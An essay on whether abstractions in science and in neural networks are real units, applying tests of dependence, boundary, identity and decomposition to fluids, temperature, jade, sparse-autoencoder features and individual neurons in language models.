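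McAllister rejects prediction as a criterion because any pattern found in one dataset will recur in the next at some level of noise. A failed prediction shows only that the noise has increased, and he thinks any limit on the increase would be arbitrary. He objects to compression because how far a pattern compresses a dataset depends on everything else that affected the data. An experimenter could rearrange those other causes until a bogus pattern compressed the data better than a real one.

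Dennett planned to respond to each chapter of the volume that includes McAllister's essay, but died before he could, as Millhouse recounts in the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). His 1991 paper still contains much of a reply, because its images have a cut-off that nobody chose. At 50% noise one can still write the image as bars plus a remainder, but the remainder takes as many bits as the image itself, so the bars save nothing, and a person who bets on them does no better than chance. Most patterns are no better than this. Fewer than one in 10⁵⁰ of the possible images agree with a given image on at least three quarters of its dots, and specifying most of those would take at least as many bits as they save.

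The rearranged experiment is not a counterexample either. If an experimenter arranges the causes so that a pattern compresses the new data, that arrangement produces the pattern, which is then no longer bogus in those data. The original pattern may have disappeared from them, as the bars disappeared from Dennett's sixth image. The new data are then poor evidence for whatever caused the original pattern, but other data may be better. Ladyman stresses that scientists accept an object when it shows up in independent kinds of measurement. Some physicists who had doubted atoms accepted them when unrelated methods gave the same number of them. McAllister has also argued against agreement between datasets as a criterion, but one can pool the measurements into a single larger dataset. A single number of atoms will help to compress that dataset, while an arbitrary pattern will not.

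McAllister also has a direct argument for his conclusion. The world causes a whole dataset, so something in the world must cause each component. This is true, but the causes of an arbitrary component may be as unrelated as Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. McAllister allows that one structure could produce many patterns, in which case there might be few structures even if every pattern is evidence of something. He doubts this, and had concluded in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* (2011) that the world contains all possible structures. His examples support a more modest claim, that one dataset can contain many real patterns and that what one scientist treats as noise may be evidence for another. Astronomers studying the spectra of stars, for instance, ignored the lines that atmospheric ozone left in their records, and a later researcher used those lines to trace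 how ozone levels had changed over the twentieth century.

### Fluids and atoms

Physicists face a similar problem whenever they describe one system at two scales. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. At the small scale, the box contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and a full description gives the position and velocity of each. At the larger scale, it contains a continuous fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equation, with smoothly varying density, pressure and temperature. Fluids do not appear in the theory of the atoms, but it would be absurd to say that there is no water in the box.

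Wallace objects to equating the fluid with all the atoms together, because the atoms are points scattered through empty space while the fluid is continuous, and because physicists do not derive the fluid from the atoms by adding up parts. If the fluid were only a convenient fiction, atoms and people would be fictions too, since atoms are themselves a large-scale description of something deeper.

Wallace calls a fluid a real pattern in the behaviour of its atoms. By what he names Dennett's Criterion, a large-scale object exists if theories that include it explain and predict well. A pattern need not resemble the things that form it. For example, physicists treat the vibrations of a crystal as a gas of particles called phonons, though a phonon is a pattern in how the atoms move and not a collection of atoms. Wallace first used the criterion to argue that the worlds in the many-worlds interpretation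 of quantum mechanics exist, a claim that remains controversial.

He also thinks the criterion leaves something unexplained. Two physicists may use the theory of fluids in exactly the same way while only one of them calls fluids real, and nothing in their work shows what they disagree about. Wallace answers by separating the mathematics from the words. Under suitable conditions, the changes over time in a small set of quantities computed from the atoms depend, to a good approximation, only on those quantities. This is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Physicists' purposes do affect how they choose to describe it in ordinary language. For example, they can treat density as basic and derive mass from it, or do the reverse, and the equations are the same.

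Unlike the bars, such patterns do not preserve every detail. Someone with the bars and the list of exceptions can restore every dot, but nobody can recover the positions of a gas's atoms from its temperature and pressure. Ladyman calls scientific patterns "lossy" for this reason. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) similarly argues that the practice of data scientists undermines Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed versions of low-level data. A theory of gases lets someone predict pressure with far less information than a description of every atom would require, but only by giving up the detail about individual atoms.

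### Applying the criterion to a proposed unit

Wallace hesitates to extend his conclusions beyond physics, but a neural network is a promising case because researchers know all of its arithmetic. A researcher who proposes that a group of neurons is a unit can check whether the group gives a shorter description of the network's behaviour, whether that description still works on new inputs, whether some members are redundant, and how elaborate an interpretation the group needs, and her hopes do not affect the results. The "an" group does well on the first check, since the model needed only the group's six neurons and four others from the same layers.

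The researcher still has to choose the inputs, and nobody would expect the same ten neurons to be enough for questions about state capitals. She also has to decide how much change in the predictions to tolerate, and whether a more accurate description is worth its extra length.

Smith's coloured shapes show how close the comparison can be. If the three colours and three shapes occur independently and equally often, picking out one of the nine combinations takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits. Naming the colour and the shape separately takes log₂ 3 bits each, which comes to the same total. The list of six features is then slightly better only because it has fewer entries to define. If red squares are more common than they would be if colour and shape were independent, the list of nine allows shorter messages, and over enough data this will make up for its three extra entries. Which list gives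 the shorter total description therefore depends on what the network encounters. But an inspector worried about red squares has a reason to give them their own entry even if they are rare and the entry makes the description longer.

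## Four tests for an abstraction

A researcher who compresses a network's behaviour into a description still has to choose the inputs, how much error to allow and how long the description can be. Four tests help to show how much of a proposed unit comes from these choices and how much from the network. The dependence test varies the choices, the boundary test looks for where the unit ends, the identity test checks whether the unit reappears under new conditions, and the decomposition test breaks it into parts.

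The ideas behind these tests come from different fields, and the four are not a standard set. Other researchers use other sets. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compares candidate units by fidelity and stability, and finds learned features more stable than neurons but less faithful. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) applies five diagnostics to groups of neurons that seem to predict when a model will hallucinate.

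### Dependence

In *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2014) imagines a universe with the same planets and particles as ours, but humans with somewhat different characteristics. If natural kinds do not depend on us at all, they are the same in both universes. By contrast, three ceiling fans and a particular geranium would form a useful group only for someone whose sole aim was to pick them out.

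To test this, a researcher keeps the system's weights and data fixed and varies the purpose, vocabulary, tools or settings used to describe it. A unit passes if the researcher finds the same unit each time, even under a different name, and fails if it changes with these choices. A unit can also partly pass, depending on how much the choices can vary before it disappears.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Each entry in the list is a latent, and the researcher decides how many there are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that if lists of different lengths recover the same units, they should differ only in completeness or resolution. It is harmless if a longer list keeps "red" and "square" and adds "striped", just as a more detailed map adds villages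 without moving the river, but a longer list that replaces "red" and "square" with "red square" has changed what counts as a unit.

The result can also depend on the size of the proposed unit. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that some latents change with the SAE's random seed, while the space they span stays much the same. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same plane with different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

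Agreement is evidence only if the choices really differed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one SAE design whose reported stability comes from starting every run at the same point, so the runs already agree perfectly before training begins.

A unit can also depend on its parts or surroundings, but only dependence on the describer bears directly on whether it is a convention. A whirlpool exists only while the water moves, but it doesn't depend on anyone's interests. The philosopher Stuart Glennan thinks it should be possible in principle to take a part out of its mechanism and study it elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* suggests that this is too strict for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. A neuron that does nothing useful without five others might fail Glennan's requirement too, but that would not make it a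 convention.

### Boundary

Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions.

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The temperature T of each cubicle changes according to

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

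where rᵢⱼ is the strength of the coupling between cubicles i and j. Let r be 1 per hour for two cubicles in the same room and 0.01 for two in different rooms. The cubicles in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees, and those in room B at 20 and 10. After two hours, the cubicles within each room differ by less than 0.2 degrees, while the rooms' averages are still 9.2 degrees apart. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen.

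There are seven ways to divide four cubicles into two groups. We can score each division by dividing the average coupling between cubicles in the same group by the average coupling between cubicles in different groups. The division into rooms scores 100. Separating one cubicle from the other three scores 1, and pairing each cubicle with one from the other room scores about 0.02. We can see that the division into rooms stands out without first choosing names or purposes.

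To blur the boundary, make the walls thinner:

| Coupling between rooms (per hour) | Score of the division into rooms | Best score of any other division | Time to halve a difference within a room | Time to halve the difference between rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 21 minutes | 17 hours |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 19 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 14 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

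In the last row, all seven divisions score 1, so anyone who still describes the heat in terms of two rooms has chosen that division themselves. A unit passes the boundary test if one boundary scores far better than the alternatives, and fails otherwise. No exact score separates passing from failing, but the difference can still be real, as with colloids.

The observer still has to decide what counts as an interaction and how long to watch. Over the first few minutes the cubicles behave as separate units, over several hours the rooms do, and after four days temperatures throughout the building are within about 0.2 degrees of each other. Craver's point about convention, from *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, therefore applies to the timescale the observer chooses. But the walls determine which boundary stands out at that timescale.

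Simon also gave a reason to expect such boundaries in living things. A watchmaker who builds stable subassemblies loses little work when interrupted, whereas one who builds the watch as a single piece has to start again. Organisms with separable parts can likewise survive damage to one of them. The argument applies less clearly to neural networks, since training adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling finished parts.

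A kind has no walls, so for kinds the test has to look for a gap in properties, such as the one between chlorine and argon. For a single unit, it looks at interactions. (Markov blankets, a statistical way of drawing boundaries, matter mainly in debates about agents.)

### Identity across regimes

The identity test comes from the philosophy of induction. Researchers want what they learn about a unit to carry over when conditions change, for example when they retrain the network, enlarge it or give it unfamiliar prompts. The unit passes if a rule fixed beforehand still picks it out after the change and their findings about it still hold.

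Researchers have to decide what counts as the same neuron before they search, because a large network has so many neurons that some will match by chance. If a random neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has a one in ten thousand chance of meeting some criterion, about 46 of the model's neurons will meet it by accident. A researcher who chooses the criterion after looking through the neurons is almost certain to find a match.

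The capital-city neuron shows why both requirements matter. Suppose a researcher retrains the model and searches for the neuron whose activity best distinguishes questions about capitals from questions about states. If she finds one but rescaling it does not change the answers, the new neuron only resembles the old one. If no single neuron meets the rule but a group of neurons performs the same function, the function has survived but no longer belongs to a single neuron. In either case, the original neuron may still be a real part of the original model, but she cannot use it to predict what the next model will do.

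Training an SAE with a new random seed tests dependence, because the language model stays the same. Training the language model itself with a new seed tests identity, because it produces a different system.

### Decomposition

Scientists often explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, the organised parts that produce it. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, distinguishes structural decomposition, which divides a system into physical components, from functional decomposition, which divides it by the roles that components play. Dividing a network into neurons is a structural decomposition, while picking out the group of six neurons that favours a vowel after "an" is a functional one. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, count any structure that serves a function in the system as a functionally relevant component, whether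 or not engineers specified it.

A unit fails this test if its parts already explain everything it was meant to explain, leaving it no explanatory role of its own. Having parts does not disqualify a unit, since water is a kind even though its molecules consist of hydrogen and oxygen atoms. To check whether a unit passes, one can fix its state and ask whether further detail about its parts improves the prediction. If it hardly does, the unit passes. For example, the mass of a heap of sand is only the sum of the masses of its grains, but someone who knows the total can predict which way a balance will tip without knowing about each grain.

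A system may also divide into units in several equally good ways. The number 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, though it has only one set of prime factors. Some researchers expect a network to have a similarly unique breakdown. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that each network has a single "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. The paper calls an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer match the network's own. This rules out an account that reaches the right output by the wrong steps.

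Pluralists think that different questions call for different decompositions. Williams and colleagues compare neural networks to organisms, which biologists study as organs, cells or molecules without treating any one level as the true one. When a longer SAE list splits one feature into several, they see this as a problem only for someone who assumes there is one correct list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a widely shared view that a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon. People choose which phenomenon to study based on their interests, but the facts determine which parts are relevant to it. For example, a kidney can be correctly described as part of the mechanism that regulates blood pressure and as part of the one that regulates the body's water and salts, without being a convention in either case.

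It is more troubling if several decompositions answer the same question equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) keeps a behaviour fixed and finds that different circuits (subsets of a network) could reproduce it, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests that the evidence may be too thin to choose between the candidates, or that the system may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient. For example, if either of an aircraft's two engines can keep it in the air, an explanation that mentions only the left engine and one that mentions only the right both describe something real. An engineer can test for this by shutting down each engine separately and then both. Thin evidence calls for a different remedy, such as limiting how complicated an explanation may be.

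Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of faithfulness does not determine which units are right, because two explanations can give identical activations but divide them differently. Similarly, walking three kilometres east and four north ends in the same place as walking five kilometres in a straight line. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also questions whether there is always one correct decomposition, since networks seem to have many equivalent ways of doing the same thing. Researchers should therefore establish uniqueness for each network rather than assume it. A decomposition fails on uniqueness only if equally good rivals remain after researchers have varied the interventions and put the same limits on every candidate.

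### Temperature and jade

Temperature passes the dependence test. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers, but heat still flows from the hotter body to the colder one. An observer who could track every molecule might not need the concept of temperature, but heat would still flow in the same direction.

The boundary test applies only indirectly, because temperature is a quantity and has no edge, though a region with a single temperature can have one. Each room in Simon's building is such a region after two hours, but not at the start, when the temperatures of its cubicles differ by ten degrees.

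Temperature does well on the identity test. The rule for measuring it is to put a thermometer in contact with something and wait until the reading settles. This works for gases, liquids and solids, and heat flows from hotter to colder in all of them. Some of what physicists learned from gases does not apply to other materials. In an ordinary gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the electrons in a metal keep a great deal of kinetic energy however cold the metal becomes.

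Temperature also has its own explanatory role. We can calculate a gas's temperature from its molecules, but once we know the temperatures of two bodies, details about individual molecules hardly help predict which way heat will flow between them. Total energy would be a poor substitute, because a lukewarm bath holds more thermal energy than a cup of boiling water, yet heat flows from the cup to the bath. Physicists sometimes use the inverse of temperature, but this is the same quantity in another form, not a rival decomposition.

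Jade does much worse. It fails the dependence test because carvers group jadeite and nephrite together and mineralogists separate them. A single jade pebble easily passes the boundary test, because its atoms hold together far more strongly than they hold to the next pebble, but jade as a kind fails it. Nephrite has a density of about 2.9 to 3.0 grams per cubic centimetre and jadeite about 3.2 to 3.4, so there is a gap inside the category. The category also lacks a clear outer edge, since the minerals that make up nephrite also occur as a form of asbestos, which nobody calls jade.

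Jade passes the identity test for a carver, because experience with jade from one quarry carries over to jade from another, but it fails for a chemist. A chemist who has analysed only jadeite will expect the next piece of jade to contain sodium and aluminium, but it may be nephrite, which contains calcium and magnesium instead. Jade also has no explanatory role of its own in chemistry, because once someone knows which of the two minerals a stone is, learning that it is jade adds nothing about its composition. Jade splits into just two minerals, and mineralogists have no equally good rival division, so it fails one half of the decomposition test and passes the other.

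Adding up passes and failures would therefore be misleading. Temperature has no boundary, yet it supports inference very well. A group of neurons might have a clear boundary in one network and no counterpart in any other, which would make it a real part of that network but not an example of a wider kind. Failing the dependence test is the most direct evidence that an abstraction is a convention, unless the method is at fault.

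### Faulty instruments

A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two fixed points can disagree at temperatures between those points, because the liquids expand differently as they warm. The disagreement comes from the scale on the instruments, but someone who treated this as a dependence test might conclude that temperature itself varies with the choice of liquid.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an analysis can go wrong. Estimation error means the result varies with the sample, the seed or the settings. Misspecification means even the best explanation the method allows fits badly, as might happen if a researcher looked only at single neurons when groups of neurons performed the computation. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Claim mismatch means the researcher measures one thing and draws a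 conclusion about another, for example by showing that a concept can be read from the activations and concluding that the network uses it. Estimation error and claim mismatch are faults of the study. Misspecification is evidence against the form of unit the method assumes, and persistent non-identifiability is evidence against the idea of a unique set of units.

One way to find the fault is to try the method on a system whose units are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were much more common than others, as in real models. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents. Three designs recovered 7–9% of the directions, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The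 fourth recovered 43%, and it recovered nearly all of them in an easier version where every direction was equally common. If one of the three weaker designs fails to find stable features in a language model, that is poor evidence that the model has none.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides larger artificial datasets with correlated and hierarchical features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat these as a minimum standard, because a design that fails when the features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, since a real model's features might not be directions.

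Such trials also show that consistent results can be wrong. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but all ended in the same kind of diffuse solution, and none recovered all the true features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* accordingly treats agreement across seeds as desirable but probably less important than faithfulness to the network's mechanisms.

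The opposite check is to run the method on a network with random weights. If it finds equally convincing units there, finding them in the trained network is no evidence that training produced them. Randomising only one block of the network can show where the result comes from. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on the SAEs themselves, holding their directions or activation patterns at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, so a high interpretability score does not show that an SAE has learned the right units.

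A researcher can also change the method and check whether it still selects the same units. When the activations of two neurons rise and fall together, a procedure that tries to select as few neurons as possible may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* therefore repeats the selection with a procedure that spreads weight across similar neurons, and again with resampled data. It treats an average overlap below 0.7 between the groups selected from different samples as a concern. Overlap is the number of neurons two groups share divided by the number that appear in either.

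The case against a unit is strong when a method recovers known units under comparable conditions and finds none in a random network, but yields different units each time it is run on the trained network. Even then, the result applies only to the form of unit the method was designed to detect. A search for single directions could yield inconsistent results in a network whose recurring units are planes.

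## Neurons

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer, so researchers can find it without a search method. The network's arithmetic treats that coordinate differently from almost every other direction in the layer, which is the best reason for thinking that neurons are real units.

### Axes that the nonlinearity singles out

The activations of a layer with two neurons are a pair of numbers, so we can plot them as a point on a plane. Because of the nonlinearity, we can't choose the plane's axes freely the way a surveyor can.

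ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It acts on each coordinate separately, so it maps the point (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the plane is first rotated 45 degrees counterclockwise, the point moves to (√2, 0). ReLU does not change this point because neither coordinate is negative, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes, so a network that applied ReLU along the rotated axes would compute something different.

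Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and normally reserve the word "neuron" for them. A neuron's index number and the scale of its activation are still conventions, unlike its direction. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the network's output. With ReLU, neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights.

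The architecture therefore privileges the neuron. A neuron could still be meaningless to a human reader, and it could be a very different kind of thing from a nerve cell.

### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers, in which every block reads from and adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. No activation function acts on the stream's coordinates. If h is the stream and a block reads it through a weight matrix W, we can rotate the stream with a matrix R and replace W with WR⁻¹. The block then computes WR⁻¹Rh, which equals Wh. If we also make matching changes wherever blocks write to the stream, the model behaves exactly as before, so the stream's coordinates should be no more significant than any other directions.

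In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirmed that rotating a trained model in this way made almost no difference to its performance, once they had adjusted a normalisation step that depends slightly on the axes. Yet in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, only 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. The kurtosis of the activations, a measure of how common extreme values are, was well above the 3 expected for arbitrary axes, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

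By elimination, they suspected Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights during training. Adam scales the change to each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, so its first step depends on little more than the gradient's signs. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient is (5, 0), the step follows the gradient. Ordinary gradient descent would follow the gradient in both cases.

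Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose past 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with a form of gradient descent, though the second run took about 16 times as many steps to perform equally well. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis, at least in a small model.

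The choice of axes can also affect what a model learns, even if those axes are arbitrary in the finished model. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started two transformers that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside their attention heads. Gradient descent kept them equivalent. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where the heads attend were 56% apart. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) finds that Adam trains a 124-million-parameter transformer less well after a random rotation of all its parameters.

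The resulting preference for the stream's own axes seems weak. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each coordinate of one model's hidden state with the most similar coordinate of another's, then measured their correlation on sentences they had not used for matching. The correlation averaged 0.27 across 12 pairs of models. Randomly rotating one model's hidden states reduced the average to 0.25, and the correlation fell in every pair. The best rotation they could find did considerably better than the original axes, so they call the original axes "partially canonical".

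### More features than neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so we can't tell from its activity alone whether a picture shows a cat or a car. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are the main evidence against treating the neuron as a unit of meaning.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (here, properties of the input) than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can give each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions, with some interference between features.

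In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in a network small enough to draw. Their toy model had to squeeze five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover all five, with a ReLU at the end. They varied how often each feature was zero:

- When every feature was usually present, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest.
- When each feature was zero in 80% of examples, the model stored four features as two opposite pairs. If one member of a pair is active, the other reads as negative and ReLU removes it. The scheme fails only when both are active, which happens in 4% of examples.
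- At 90%, the model stored all five as a pentagon. A feature active at strength 1 then registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, and the model has to filter this out.

Rare features make superposition worthwhile because they seldom interfere with each other. The two numbers in this model are not strictly neurons, since no nonlinearity acts on them directly. However, neurons with one meaning and neurons with several both formed in the paper's other toy models. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far any of this carried over to real networks.

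The idea nevertheless led many researchers to stop interpreting neurons and look for directions instead, mostly with SAEs. Others tried to train networks with less superposition.

Superposition does not make neurons arbitrary, however. As de Varda and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds to several things may still respond to them more selectively than a random mixture of neurons would. Polysemantic neurons are a problem for the view that each neuron has one meaning, but the ReLU argument does not imply that view.

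### Whether the same neurons recur

If a neuron is a natural division of the task and not just of one network, it should reappear when the network is trained again. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in models trained from five random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, to allow for matches that would occur even if individual neurons were not meaningful units. They counted a neuron as universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5.

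Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in another model, Pythia-160M, but reached 4.16% in the smaller GPT2-small. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cautions that the difference between the two GPT2 sizes may come from the score. If a larger model has better chance matches among its mixed neurons, the amount subtracted grows and fewer neurons qualify.

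The few universal neurons tend to have large weights and a strongly negative constant, so they are rarely active but sometimes very active, and most have a clear interpretation. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another lowers the probability of numbers that look like years. The activity of most other neurons is closer to a bell curve. Learning that a neuron recurs thus makes several other properties probable, as Slater's theory requires of a natural kind. "Universal neuron" may be a better candidate for a kind than "neuron" is, although it has no sharp boundary. In GPT2-small models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) counted 11.3% of neurons as universal with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

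Nandan and colleagues also followed these neurons through training, and more than 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Silencing them changed the models' predictions substantially, while silencing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, reportedly made little difference. That would be a remarkable result, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

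Neurons that matter to a particular task can be much less stable. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) studied how the model OpenCoder-1.5B represented 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for", as it trained on two trillion tokens. He defined the carriers of an element as the 5% of neurons that respond most distinctively to it. The model's predictions at the 16 elements that constrain what comes next had stopped improving after 4% of training, but the carriers of all 169 elements were still changing at the end.

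Wilam then removed the current carriers from the finished model, which raised its prediction error by 0.40 nats more than removing equally many random neurons did (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Removing the carriers he had identified 4% of the way through training raised it by only 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, a difference he could not distinguish from chance. The changes in carriers were not random, though, since 57% of the neurons that left a set of carriers later returned, against 17% of comparable neurons. The model seems to have a lasting pool of suitable neurons, with different ones acting as carriers at different times.

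These findings are compatible with the persistence of universal neurons because the two studies selected neurons differently. Nandan's team chose neurons that had close counterparts in other models, while Wilam chose the neurons that responded most to a given piece of grammar.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that some neurons must recur across two networks whose activations in two successive layers match up to a linear transformation and a shift. A ReLU neuron bends the network's response where its input crosses zero, and a linear transformation can neither remove that bend nor create a new one. The bends in the two networks must therefore coincide, so each neuron used for the task has a counterpart in the other network. If the task requires at least m neurons in a layer of d, at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons must match.

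For a network with 100 neurons, the theorem guarantees 90% recurrence if the task needs 90 of them, but only 5% if it needs five. Real language models also match only approximately, and may have many more neurons than any solution requires. The low recurrence rates in GPT-2 therefore don't contradict the theorem, which gives little reason to expect higher ones.

### Tracing behaviour through neurons

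Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account for almost all of its preference for the correct verb on a standard benchmark of subject-verb agreement, though one would expect an explanation in terms of neurons to be far longer if most features are spread over many neurons. They estimated how much each neuron affected the choice of verb, kept the 200 or so most important ones and held the rest at their average activation. This preserved the model's preference almost completely. Holding those 200 at their averages instead almost eliminated it. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller for the same accuracy.

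Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the output of the block that contains the neurons, after its last weight matrix has mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves. No nonlinearity acts directly on these output coordinates, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger. This supports the privileged-basis argument in a working model, because the axes on which the nonlinearity acts give a much shorter description than the axes one step later.

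The benchmark result does not show that each of the 200 neurons has a single meaning. The benchmark uses four simple sentence patterns, and a neuron that helps with verbs there may do something unrelated in other texts. It was also harder to find neurons that people could interpret than to find a small set. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers' method selected 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of a group altered the model's top answer in five of the six cases, so the groups clearly affect the output, even though people chose which neurons to put in them.

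### Training networks with sparse weights

Researchers can also try to prevent superposition during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

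The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a string of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

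Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake is better evidence of having found working parts than giving each part a plausible label.

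Even so, some neurons in the sparse models kept several meanings, especially in harder tasks. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao's team thinks they will probably never match the most capable models.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, applied a stricter test to still smaller units, individual weights. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight passed if its rule accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect while covering no more than half of all positions, and if both conditions also held on new text. In Gao's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed. In a pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed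 in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one.

That last comparison suggests that a network's parts can become easier to interpret without any change in its architecture, and this is probably true of neurons too. If so, how well neurons match concepts depends on how the network was trained and isn't part of what makes something a neuron. We can therefore infer little about a given neuron in a dense model from success with sparse ones.

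### Artificial and biological neurons

Biological neurons are living cells, most of which communicate by electrical pulses. An artificial neuron is a number that the network recomputes at each position in a text. Artificial neurons are named after biological ones because both combine many inputs and respond nonlinearly.

Neuroscience offers further parallels. Some cells in the human temporal lobe respond to one particular person, whether shown in a photograph or named in writing. Many cells in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several aspects of a task at once, much like polysemantic neurons. Wilam borrows the term "representational drift" from neuroscientists, who coined it for cases where the cells that carry a piece of information change while the animal's behaviour stays the same.

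de Varda and colleagues compared models with brains directly, using scans of people who were reading sentences. They matched each small region of the brain's language network with the model coordinate that best predicted its activity. Randomly rotating the model's axes lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. But each region in such a scan contains a very large number of cells, so the result says almost nothing about whether a coordinate resembles a cell.

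The parallels between biological and artificial neurons mostly concern populations of neurons, and they may arise in any large network that learns by adjusting many connections. Researchers who study how information is spread over such networks may have reason to group the two together. But for explaining how a single neuron works or fails, "neuron" is more like "jade", a name shared by two different minerals.

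### The four tests applied to neurons

**Dependence.** As a coordinate in a network, a neuron does not depend on who studies it. Engineers chose the nonlinearity, but once they have built the network, researchers with different aims or tools will find the same neurons. But the meaning a researcher assigns to a neuron can depend on which inputs she examines. If she tests only questions about capitals, she may label a neuron "capital" and miss what it does elsewhere. When Gao and colleagues checked the units of their quotation-mark circuit against the whole training distribution, only some kept a single meaning.

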